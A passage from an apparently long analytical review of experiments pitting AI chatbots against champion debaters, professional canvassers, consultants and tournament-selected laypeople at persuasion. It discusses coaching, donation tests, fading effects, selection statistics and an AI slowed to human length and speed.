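The debaters may have gained little partly because the scores on their old conversations were too noisy to learn from. People's answers change for many reasons, and each debater had only about 18 conversations to study. Suppose, for illustration, that the shifts of individual persuadees have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a debater tried one approach in nine conversations and another in nine more, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 15 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 7 points. An approach that was really 2 points better could easily look worse. The AI's instructions came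 from tests on tens of thousands of people, which can detect such a difference.

Debaters could avoid this problem by reading the AI's replies and imitating them. But they would find it hard to imitate a reply of several hundred words while a stranger waits for them to type it.

A larger gain would also have been hard to interpret, because all the returning debaters received the coaching. They had already held about 20 conversations each, and they may have been keener than the 13 who didn't return. Coaching a random half of them would have shown what the tool added. The experiment still shows that a group of unusually able people, with around 16 hours of paid preparation and plenty of practice, did not catch up with the AI.

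### Why the debaters trailed by both 4.6 and 6.0 points

The paper gives two figures for AI's lead over the debaters before coaching, both based on the same debater conversations. The lead is 4.6 points using AI's average result across all three attitude experiments, and 6.0 points using only AI's result in the debaters' own experiment, where AI did better than that average.

| Human group | Compared with | Human effect | AI effect | AI's lead |
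|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | AI in all three experiments | 8.3 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| Debaters | AI in the same experiment | 8.3 | 14.3 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | AI in the same experiment | 9.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | AI in all three experiments | 6.9 | 12.8 | 5.9 |

The AI effects in the table are sums of the human effect and AI's lead, so they are approximate.

Both figures show a clear lead for AI, but the 6.0 is cleaner because the computer assigned people from the same pool, over the same period, to a debater or an AI. The 4.6 uses more conversations, but some of them took place months later. The research by Chen, Kalla and Le has a similar problem with its borrowed advertising results, though the problem is much milder here because the platform and the questions stayed the same.

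The distinction matters most when measuring the effect of coaching. AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from within one experiment, so the right baseline is the 6.0-point lead, which means coaching cut AI's lead by 1.9 points. Using the 4.6-point lead instead would make the drop look like half a point.

Even that drop is uncertain. If we treat the two estimates as independent, its margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the lead may not have shrunk at all. Only part of the drop came from the debaters, who improved by 1.0 point in the direct comparison, or 1.4 if we subtract one effect in the table from the other. The rest came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first.

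The canvassers' 5.9-point deficit is also a pooled figure. AI's effect was above its overall average in both debater experiments, so it was probably below average in the canvassers' experiment, where its lead was probably smaller than 5.9 points. However, Hackenburg and colleagues report no meaningful differences between the experiments, and their confidence interval for the pooled lead is 4.3 to 7.5 points.

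### Canvassers on policy

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Unlike debaters, who compete for fun or for titles, canvassers persuade strangers for a living. Half of those recruited had held about 10,000 conversations or more over their careers, on behalf of various causes.

The canvassers saw the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They competed for the same top prizes as the debaters but got no bonus for each conversation. Their persuasive effect was 6.9 points, which was below the debaters' 8.3 and about the same as that of laypeople selected through a tournament.

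One reason to test canvassers was that earlier field experiments had shown that long doorstep conversations can change political attitudes for months. But the people in those experiments were talking about politics. Fundraisers mostly ask for money for a charity that few people oppose, which is different from arguing for a higher pension age. The fundraisers may have learned from their 10,000 conversations how to keep a stranger talking and when to ask for a commitment, but neither skill helps much in winning a policy argument with someone who has already agreed to a paid chat.

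### Canvassers asking for money

The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a task much closer to their job. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers therefore gave persuadees a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, let them donate any part of it to that charity. The 18 canvassers again earned £140 an hour. The study's totals imply that all but one had also taken part in the third experiment, so the two experiments tested largely the same people.

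The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 as the AI because it had performed best in the earlier experiments, but they did not choose the canvassers by performance. They also gave the AI new instructions to present concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

The new instructions were sensible because giving people information about an issue doesn't seem to make them act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, compared several sets of instructions for AI. In one of its experiments, instructions that stressed information were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at changing behaviour. How much people felt they had learned predicted changes in their attitudes but not in their behaviour. An AI that wins arguments about policy could therefore be a poor fundraiser, so the result of the third experiment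 could not show who would win the fourth.

AI also outperformed the canvassers at raising donations. In the November revision, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 and 6.4 pence, the basis for its claim that AI was "nearly 3x more effective".

The difference between AI and the canvassers is more reliable than the ratio of their effects. In the June analysis, AI was 10.8 pence ahead, with a confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1. But the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. If the true figure was near the top of that range, AI was only about 1.3 times as effective, but if it was near the bottom, the ratio could be much larger.

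According to the same analysis, AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more. Persuadees rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about their partner's persuasion techniques, such as helping them plan to donate or getting them to agree to small steps first. The questions covered seven techniques, but the researchers had told the AI to use only one of them. It may have used the other six without instructions. But persuadees also found the AI more enjoyable and more empathetic, and people who enjoyed a conversation may have given it high ratings on every question.

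Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in these experiments but calls the set-ups contrived, and argues that donations of fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donation decisions. The firm's own record supports this objection. Its Save the Children donors gave about £36.50 on average, more than 36 times the maximum possible in the donation experiment, and they gave their own money rather than part of a bonus they had just received.

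Canvassers also have to get people to stop and listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, sees the fundraising result as evidence that AI can outdo experienced campaigners, at least in an experiment, but considers winning people's attention harder than persuading them. At the door, a canvasser may use most of their skill in the first ten seconds. The researchers paid the persuadees to talk, so that skill had no effect on the result. The experiment still shows that AI was better at persuading people who had already agreed to talk.

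### What was left months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone they had tried to persuade to a follow-up survey. Typically, ten months had passed since the conversation for people in the first two experiments, five months for those in the third, and four and a half for those in the fourth. People answered the attitude questions again, and those from the donation experiment received another £1 and decided how much of it to give to Save the Children.

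By the follow-up, most of the effect of both AI and human persuaders on attitudes had disappeared, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before.

As effects fade, it becomes much harder to tell which persuader was better. Suppose AI and the debaters each kept a fifth of their original effect. A lead of 6 points would shrink to 1.2, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take about 25 times as many people. The study was large enough to show which was more persuasive on the day of the conversation, but a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an autumn election needs to know which would have the larger effect after several months.

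The fading may matter less to fundraisers. Save the Children says in *Face to face fundraising* that it uses this method to gain long-term support through regular gifts. Someone who signs up for a monthly donation at the door may keep paying after the conversation has stopped influencing their opinions, because cancelling takes a separate decision. In the experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI could ask for that kind of commitment.

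### Experts away from their usual medium

An expert can lose because the AI is more persuasive or because the test measures something the expert doesn't normally do. Competitive debating differs from these chats in both form and audience. At the World Universities Debating Championships, each debater gives a seven-minute speech, which is about 1,050 words at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. Opponents may interrupt for up to 15 seconds if the speaker lets them, but WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) states that these interruptions do not start a dialogue. In the experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per message, so even in a conversation of the maximum ten turns they would have written only about half as many words as a speech contains. They also had to divide those words into short replies to someone whose objections they didn't know in advance.

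Debating judges do a different job from persuadees. Schut (2007), in *Judges' Guideline*, tells judges to assess the quality of a team's argument, set aside their own opinion on the subject, and not make a team lose because it failed to persuade them. In the experiment, only the persuadee's own opinion counted. A debater who wins by exposing a flaw in the other team's logic may do worse with a stranger who takes the same move as an insult.

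WSDC, the world championship for school teams, tells its judges to decide as "the ordinary intelligent voter" would, so debaters do practise making arguments that a non-specialist can follow. But a judge has to listen to both sides to the end and pick the better one, and can do that without changing their own mind.

The canvassers were probably even further from their usual medium. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Appco UK* lists face-to-face fundraising as the firm's expertise, and Worldwide Cancer Research's *Face to face fundraising* says that Appco does the charity's door-to-door fundraising. The firm also runs contact centres, so some of its staff may have worked by telephone, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that they persuade people by typing. A canvasser on a doorstep can smile, show a photograph, and respond immediately to doubt in someone's voice. Most of this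 experience is useless in a text chat, where slow typing is also a handicap.

Some evidence suggests that the canvassers would not have beaten the AI in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. If speech adds so little, it would not close a gap of around 6 points. But neither study compared an AI with experienced professionals working in their usual way. A telephone experiment, with canvassers speaking and an AI using a synthetic voice, would test the canvassers more fairly and be easier to run than one on doorsteps.

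#### No pasting and no typing ahead

Two rules on the chat platform made typing even slower. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so that human persuaders couldn't use text written by a chatbot. They also stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. The rules applied to everyone, but they didn't slow the AI, which could write a full reply in less than a second.

For the debaters, these rules greatly reduced the value of preparation. Eight hours of research could help them know what to say, but they still had to retype every statistic in each conversation. People who answer the same objections all day by text message would normally keep their best answers ready to paste. In an ordinary messaging app, they could also start writing while the other person was still typing. The November revision acknowledges that the platform may have slowed human persuaders compared with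 settings where they can paste prepared answers.

The researchers needed some protection against AI-written text, but they could have kept it and still allowed prepared answers. For example, each debater could have written paragraphs under supervision before the experiment, then inserted them into the chat with a click. That would have shown how much of AI's lead depended on making people compose everything on the spot.

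#### Different preparation for each group

The debaters were 1.4 points more persuasive than the canvassers, but the two groups received very different help, so this doesn't show that debating is the better training.

| | Debaters | Coached debaters | Canvassers (policy experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 43 | 19 |
| Pay per hour | £30 | £30 | £140 |
| Average bonus per conversation | £8.50 | £10 | None |
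| Notice of the issues | 3 weeks | About 6 weeks in total | 1 week |
| Paid preparation | About 8 hours | About 16 hours in total | None |
| Earlier conversations on the platform | About 5 | About 25 | None |
| Chose the issues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Persuasive effect | 8.3 points | 9.7 points | 6.9 points |

The canvassers could prepare in their own time, but the researchers did not pay them to. They had no practice chats and had to defend policies chosen for them. Their hourly pay was far higher than the debaters', but apart from the four top prizes, it didn't depend on how well they did. With the same research time and practice, the canvassers might have matched the debaters.

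The table also shows that "experts" is too simple a label for the humans in this study. The coached debaters had a strong record in a related skill and had prepared a lot for the actual task. The canvassers had long experience of persuading strangers, but almost no preparation for doing it by text on these issues. The debaters' loss to AI is therefore good evidence that several weeks of effort by talented people aren't enough to match AI in this format. The canvassers' loss mainly shows how well their skills carry over to text chat with so little preparation.

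None of the human persuaders knew the people they were talking to. Canvassers normally talk to strangers, but a lot of everyday persuasion takes place between friends, or between doctors and patients. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

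## The best of many human attempts

Most of the human persuaders described so far took part because of their credentials or because they were easy to recruit. A researcher who wants a stronger opponent for the AI can instead select by results, running an earlier test and keeping the messages or people that did best. How much this helps depends on how much the candidates differ and how accurately the test measures those differences.

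### How much campaign advertisements differ

Many campaigns already choose their advertisements this way. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 videos that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested through a company called Swayable around the 2018 and 2020 American elections. In each of the 146 experiments, respondents saw either one of a campaign's videos or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one about smoking. Most then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The researchers had every test of this kind in the company's archive, so campaigns couldn't hide the ones that went badly.

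Even if all the videos were equally persuasive, their test results would differ by chance. Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much variation chance would produce and treated the rest as real differences between videos. The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, shows how persuasive the best of ten videos would be, on average, if a campaign could identify it perfectly.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | Spread of true effects (points) | Expected best of ten (points) |
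|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 |

The spread was about half the average effect, so if the effects followed a bell curve, about one in six videos would persuade at least 50% more people than the average one.

In the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a 43-second tuition video was less persuasive than four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 points and the AI by 20.3. If the video was an average advertisement, and if advertisements about policies vary as much as those about candidates, one that was a standard deviation better would raise support by 13.5 × 1.5 ≈ 20 points. About one advertisement in six would then have matched the AI. But if the video was already among the best of its kind, searching for a better one would have gained little.

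In presidential elections, even a very thorough search would probably not have found a video as persuasive as an AI chatbot. The archive contains 292 presidential videos, and the bell curve implies that the best of them had a true effect of about 1.8 points. The pro-Harris chatbot that Lin and colleagues tested moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different elections and different kinds of voters.

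#### What testing gains

Hewitt and colleagues also simulated how much a Senate campaign would gain from testing its advertisements. They assumed that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make, each test respondent costs $2.50, and untested advertising wins one vote for every $200 spent. The simulated campaign made several advertisements, tested them, and spent the rest of its money showing the winner. Its best strategy was to spend 10–13% of its media budget on making and testing alternatives.

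With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the roughly 5,000 that untested advertising would have won, a gain of 32%. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to about 25,000, a gain of 61%. The percentage gain was larger because a bigger budget pays for more ads to choose from and more accurate tests.

These gains depend on the assumption that an advertisement that is 50% better in a survey is also 50% better in a real election. The researchers know of no test of this assumption, and they assume that effects are about 100 times smaller in elections than in surveys. However, in other researchers' data, they found that policy advertisements that did better in one survey also tended to do better in another six months later. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells survey tests of advertisements.

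A campaign could save the cost of testing advertisements if it knew in advance what makes them work. To look for such rules, research assistants rated the videos on features such as tone, emotion, use of facts and who was speaking. Only "pushiness", meaning how forcefully a video told viewers what to think or do, had a significant link with persuasiveness, in the same direction, in every set of elections for which the researchers tested it. They tested it only in the two sets from 2020, and the link applied only to how favourably people viewed the candidate, not to how they planned to vote.

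The main features together explained 32% of the variation in effects on voting in 2018, 39% in the lower-level races of 2020, and none in that year's presidential race, according to the figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. The features that mattered in one election mostly didn't matter in the next, so a campaign in 2020 could not have relied on the lessons of 2018.

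### Experts as judges of messages

Consultants who can't test their drafts, like those whose messages were compared with GPT-4's, have to rely on their own judgement. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) found that professional judgement is a poor guide.

Researchers collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. The messages came from real material, including advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The researchers measured each message's effect in an experiment with 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict the results. Of the practitioners, 91% said they were directly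 involved in developing messages.

Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help either.

The predictions may have been slightly better than they looked. Each message had fewer than 400 observations, so the measured effects were partly due to chance, and even a perfect judge would have got some predictions wrong. Experts also did better in another study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages encouraging people to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. The experts' advantage might have come partly from expecting smaller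 effects, which wouldn't help anyone choose between two messages.

A researcher who asks a panel of consultants to choose the best human message may therefore end up with something close to a random choice. Consultants who choose a draft by instinct also seem to get little of the benefit that a campaign gets from testing. They may still write better than other people, since a good writer might produce ten strong drafts without being able to tell which is the strongest.

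### The most-shared messages

The number of times a message was shared is an easy substitute for a test, because social media platforms record it automatically. Lim and Schmälzle used it to choose human messages in *Artificial intelligence for health message generation* (2023). They collected 42,646 tweets about folic acid, a vitamin that helps prevent birth defects, and sorted them by number of retweets. After removing duplicates, tweets in other languages and most that seemed to be selling something, they kept 30 of the most retweeted. Half came from official sources such as the World Health Organization.

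The AI was a 7-billion-parameter version of Bloom, a freely available language model. It wrote 600 messages, each starting with one of six openings that the researchers had adapted from the popular tweets. The researchers drew 60 of the messages at random and kept 30. Two groups, 109 students and 40 women aged 25 to 35, then rated these and the tweets from 1 to 5 for clarity and for how suitable their content was for informing the public. Both groups rated the AI's messages significantly higher. Most of the AI's messages scored around 4, while the tweets' scores were more spread out, with many between 3 and 3.5.

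The ratings don't show whether anyone became more likely to take folic acid. Bai and colleagues point out that messages people view positively are often more persuasive, but that making people like a message more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Lim and Schmälzle chose to study awareness, so this limitation affects what others can conclude about persuasion more than it undermines their own findings.

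The number of retweets is an even less direct measure of persuasion than a rating, because it depends heavily on how many people see the tweet. Suppose a health agency with a million followers posts a dull reminder, and one follower in a thousand shares it, for 1,000 retweets. A midwife with 5,000 followers posts a much better message, which one follower in fifty shares, for 100 retweets. A ranking by retweets would put the dull reminder far ahead.

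People who share a message usually agreed with it already. Someone who retweets advice about folic acid probably believed in folic acid before reading the tweet, while the person a campaign needs to persuade may scroll past. Lim and Schmälzle acknowledge that they can't know why people retweeted the messages, but consider it plausible that popular tweets contain something worth sharing. That is reasonable, and the tweets are a sensible sample of what succeeds on social media, but they aren't necessarily the 30 most persuasive human messages about folic acid.

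The researchers also selected the AI's messages, using criteria better suited to the test. They discarded messages with clearly false information or unverifiable references and, where they had a choice, preferred those with more content than hashtags. These faults would lower a message's rating for clarity or quality. The tweets had to be popular, but nobody removed vague or hard-to-follow ones. A fairer test would have applied the same checks to both sets.

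### Whether the AI should get its best draft too

If the human side enters its best message out of a hundred and the AI enters its first attempt, selection gives the humans an advantage unrelated to how well they write. The Zurich experiment on Reddit had the opposite problem, since the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts and most users presumably wrote one. A researcher who wants to know which side writes better should give both the same number of candidates and use the same test to pick each side's entry.

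Comparing each side's best message instead of a random one can change which side wins, even if both sides get the same number of attempts. Suppose an AI's messages have an average effect of 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, while human messages have an average effect of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2. If each side enters a random message, the AI wins by a point on average. The best of ten messages is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If testing always identified the best message, the humans would therefore win by about 7.1 points to 6.5, because their messages vary more.

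Whether human messages vary more in persuasiveness than AI messages is an open question. Lim and Schmälzle measured how similar messages were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The AI's messages averaged 0.59 with one another, and the tweets averaged 0.43. Part of that difference arises because the AI's messages shared six openings, which the researchers left in for this comparison. Messages with similar meanings may also differ in persuasiveness. But if one model's drafts tend to resemble one another, the AI has less to gain from selection than a group of different people does.

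In practice, the AI would produce more drafts than the human writers. Bloom wrote its 600 messages in a little over an hour, and no group of human writers could match that for the same money. A campaign would want to know what each side can produce within the same budget, so the test shouldn't limit the AI to the number of drafts that people can write.

Having many drafts is less of an advantage than it seems, because testing a message costs the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. At $2.50 per respondent, showing each of 600 messages to 1,000 people would cost $1.5 million. A campaign that can afford to test only ten messages has to choose those ten by a cheaper method, such as its staff's judgement or another AI. If that method is little better than chance, the other 590 drafts add almost nothing.

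### A tournament for persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues selected people by their results. They wanted to know whether some people are as gifted at persuasion as "superforecasters", who consistently outperform others in prediction tournaments, are at forecasting. Before the first of their live-chat experiments, they ran a preregistered three-week tournament on the same platform and with the same task. The entrants were 1,154 crowdworkers, representative of the UK population, who held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 persuadees.

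The tournament had four rounds, and the entrants with the highest estimated persuasive ability in each round advanced to the next. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where 87 of them, labelled "selected laypeople", argued against the AI's record. Another 132 crowdworkers, also representative of the UK, took part without being tested first.

| | Random laypeople | Selected laypeople |
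|---|---|---|
| People | 132 | 87 |
| Pay per hour | £12 | £24 |
| Prizes | £10 for the top tenth | £250 to £1,000 for the top four |
| Average bonus per conversation | None | About £8 |
| Advance notice | None | 4 days |
| Earlier conversations on the platform | None | About 13 |
| Persuasive effect | 4.7 points | 7.2 points |
| AI's lead | 8.2 points | 5.6 points |

The selected laypeople were about one and a half times as persuasive as the random ones, and only about a point behind the champion debaters. So an AI's lead over "ordinary people" can shrink by almost a third without any professionals taking part, though the remaining lead was still large.

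The table also shows why the extra 2.5 points can't be attributed to selection alone. The selected laypeople also had twice the hourly pay, a reason to try hard in every conversation, time to prepare, and about three hours of practice. They got little feedback on that practice, learning only whether they had advanced, but someone on their fourteenth conversation knows how the platform works, what objections people raise, and how much they can type before the other person loses patience.

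The researchers could have isolated the effect of selection by also inviting back a random sample of tournament entrants and giving them the same practice, notice and pay as the winners. Any difference between the two groups would then have come from selection. Without such a group, the best available check is to calculate how much selection could plausibly have contributed.

### Why winners disappoint

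People who score highest on one test usually do worse on the next, even if they try just as hard. A high score comes partly from ability and partly from luck. Choosing the highest scores picks out people who had both, and on the next test they are just as able but, on average, less lucky.

The same thing can happen to messages. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a message based on reciprocity that had increased people's intentions to follow public health advice. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They suggested that the first result may have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

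How much a group of winners should really differ from the average depends on three quantities:

**Expected gain = i × r × spread**

The first term, i, measures how strict the selection is. It is how many standard deviations the winners' average score is above the average of everyone tested. For the top tenth of a bell curve, i is 1.755. The spread is the standard deviation of people's true persuasive ability. The remaining term, r, is the correlation between people's scores and their true ability, which equals the square root of the score's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. It ranges from 0 for a test that measures only luck to 1 for a perfect test.

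Suppose that persuaders' true effects have a spread of 2 points, that the result of a single conversation varies around the persuader's true effect by 20 points, and that everyone holds 13 conversations. All three are assumptions, though 13 is about what the selected laypeople averaged. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Averaging 13 conversations reduces the noise from 20 points to 20 ÷ √13 ≈ 5.5.
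2. Real differences contribute 2² = 4 to the variance of the scores, and noise contributes 20² ÷ 13 ≈ 30.8.
3. The reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 30.8), or between 0.11 and 0.12, so r is about 0.34.
4. The expected gain is 1.755 × 0.34 × 2 ≈ 1.2 points.

The scores themselves would have a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, so the top tenth would average about 10 points more than everyone else. Only 1.2 of those points would reflect ability, and the other nine or so would not recur in the next experiment. A study that reported its winners' scores from the test that selected them would greatly exaggerate how good the best humans are. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by measuring the 7.2 points in new conversations after the tournament.

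The gain from finding the most persuasive people depends strongly on how much people differ in persuasiveness. Larger differences put the best further above the average and also make them easier to identify with the test.

| Assumed spread of true ability | Reliability after 13 conversations | Expected gain for the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 0.02 | 0.2 points |
| 1 point | 0.03 | 0.3 points |
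| 2 points | 0.12 | 1.2 points |
| 3 points | 0.23 | 2.5 points |

Selection could explain the whole 2.5-point difference between the two groups of laypeople only if the spread were about 3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a spread of only 0.7 across all their human groups, in which case selection would add almost nothing. So practice, preparation and pay probably account for much of the difference. These estimates are imprecise, though. The 2.5-point difference could be off by as much as 2 points in either direction, and if the noise per conversation were 15 points instead of 20, selection would add 1.5 points with a spread of 2.

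A longer test would have found better persuaders. If each entrant had held 100 conversations, the reliability with a spread of 2 would have risen to 0.5 and the expected gain to 2.5 points. But testing all 1,154 people this way would have taken 115,400 conversations, about twelve times as many as the tournament had. Even a perfect test would have gained only 3.5 points, the amount by which the top tenth's true average exceeds the whole group's.

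The real tournament was also more complicated than the formula. Entrants averaged about eight conversations each, not 13, because those who lost in the early rounds stopped. This was efficient because more of the conversations went to people who might win, but some strong persuaders probably had bad luck in the first round and were eliminated. After selection in stages, the remaining entrants' abilities also no longer follow a bell curve, and some of those invited at the end may have declined. Simulating the actual rounds would give a better estimate than applying the formula once, but the same trade-off between luck and ability would remain.

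### Whether any one person beat the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in their first two experiments to check whether any individual beat the AI. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters were counted once before coaching and once after. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 points in those experiments.

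The debater's 9.9 is an adjusted score. The researchers pulled each person's raw score towards the average of their group, a method statisticians call shrinkage, and pulled less reliable scores more strongly. Suppose a persuader in a group that averages 7 points scores 20 over 13 conversations. With a reliability of 0.115, the shrunken estimate is 7 + 0.115 × (20 − 7) ≈ 8.5 points. This is a better guess than 20 at how the person would do next time, because most people with such a high score were lucky.

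But shrinkage makes it nearly impossible for anyone to beat the AI when the estimated spread is small. The coached debaters averaged 9.7 points and held about 25 conversations each. With a spread of 0.7 points and noise of 20 points per conversation, the reliability of one debater's score is about 0.03. To get an estimate of 13.9, a debater would need a raw score about 140 points above the group's average, on a scale that only goes up to 100. That nobody exceeded the AI therefore mostly follows from the finding that persuaders differed little.

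The researchers also ran the analysis without shrinkage, testing whether each person's own score was significantly above the AI's average at a threshold that luck alone would pass 5% of the time. Three of the 318 estimates passed. If every persuader were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed by chance (318 × 0.05), so they treated the three as luck.

The benchmark of 16 overstates how many persuaders would pass by luck, because most were clearly worse than the AI. With noise of 20 points per conversation, and if everyone were exactly as good as their group's average, only about one of the 318 should have passed. Three did, which is slightly more, so a few people may really have been much better than the rest of their group. But none of the three results is convincing given the number of tests. The strongest had a p-value of 0.010, and with 318 tests it would need to be about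 0.00016.

Much therefore depends on whether the spread between persuaders is small. The researchers estimated it as zero within the first group of debaters, because the 56 debaters' scores differed no more than luck would make them. The debaters could still have differed in skill. With about 18 conversations each, luck would give their scores a variance of about 22. A true spread of 2 points would add only 4, which the experiment could easily have missed. When comparing whole distributions, the researchers replaced the zero with 0.7, the estimate from all groups combined.

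The selected laypeople seem to have varied more. The researchers calculated that a new person from that group would have a 0.09% chance of being more persuasive than the AI, the highest of any group. If the group's persuasiveness follows a bell curve centred on 7.2 points, that chance implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. The best of the 87 would then be expected to reach about 12.5 points, much closer to the AI than the shrunken estimates suggest.

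Other research suggests that some people are more persuasive than others. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* links people's characteristics to how persuasive readers considered their writing, though not to whether anyone changed their mind. If these traits also predict success in live conversation, a researcher could combine them with test scores to choose people more accurately.

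The most direct way to settle the matter would be to bring back the few highest scorers for many more conversations. With noise of 20 points per conversation, measuring one person's effect with a standard error of 1 point takes 400 conversations, or about 93 hours at 14 minutes each. The AI's 13.9 points is an average over several models, so a person who beat it would still need to be compared with the best model.

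## An AI held to human length and speed

Besides finding better human persuaders, researchers can make the contest with AI closer by taking away the AI's advantage in volume. For written messages, they ask both sides to write the same length. In live chat they also have to slow the AI down, because otherwise it would send its short replies instantly while people were still typing theirs.

### Equal length in written messages

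A model doesn't always write to the length requested. In the experiment with political consultants, GPT-4's messages fell about 16 words short of the length Hackenburg and colleagues had asked for. The instructions also differed, because the consultants had an upper limit and could stop once they had made their case, while GPT-4 had a target length. Unlike a limit, a target can make a writer pad a short argument.

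Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked several models to rewrite short texts, such as headlines and remarks from debates, to sound either more persuasive or less persuasive at about the same length. GPT-4 kept to the length most closely and Llama 3 strayed furthest. The models tended to write more when asked to sound persuasive and less when asked to tone a text down, so a model may exceed a length limit because its task is to persuade.

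When the researchers dropped the length requirement, GPT-4's rewrites scored clearly higher. But the scores came from a program that predicts how persuasive people would find the language, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The program was also trained on pairs of texts meant to be equally long, so it may be less reliable when one text is much longer than the other.

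There is less evidence about how length affects opinions. In the HPV vaccination trial, the chatbot with short replies wrote fewer than half as many words as the normal one and had a smaller effect, but the two margins of error overlap widely. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared conversations with a 200-word message from the same model. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation's effect was 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation's was 3.6 points larger. The conversations averaged seven turns and probably contained far more than 200 words, so the gain may come from the extra text, from the AI's ability to reply, or from both. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from conversation.

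Comparisons at roughly equal length have mostly been close. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did about as well as lay writers, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly behind them, and GPT-4 matched the consultants on their own side of an issue. GPT-4's lead on right-leaning messages is the main exception. All these models are old, so the results don't show how persuasive a current model could be in 200 words.

### Slowing the AI in live chat

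The experiment in which the debaters returned after coaching also included an AI held to human length and speed. Hackenburg and colleagues gave it targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, based on the debaters' pace in the first experiment. This constrained AI held 1,396 conversations.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
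| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

The constrained AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), so neither side is likely to have led by more than about 1.7 points.

The unconstrained AI had an effect of about 13.8 points in that experiment, so the constrained version kept roughly 70% of the effect with less than a fifth of the words per message. The extra text added little persuasion per word, but it was enough to make the AI more persuasive than the debaters.

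The constrained AI's effect of about 9.6 points was well above the canvassers' 6.9 and the random laypeople's 4.7. The comparison is rough, because those figures come from other experiments and nobody slowed the AI to the laypeople's pace. Still, it suggests that volume and speed explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters but only part of its lead over less persuasive groups.

The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. They could have separated the two by also testing one version of the AI that sent short replies instantly and another that sent long replies after a delay. Speed might matter even if the text stayed the same. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Someone who waits a minute and a half for 55 words has plenty of time to think of them.

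The limits also raised persuadees' ratings of the AI's human-likeness by 7.5 points. In Tomaino's experiments, people who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. If the same effect occurred here, the constrained AI lost some persuasiveness because more people took it for a person.

The researchers did not match the number of turns, so conversations could still differ in length even when the messages were equally long. At 55 words per message, one extra turn adds a fifth to the text of a five-turn conversation.

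#### Keeping the average length on target

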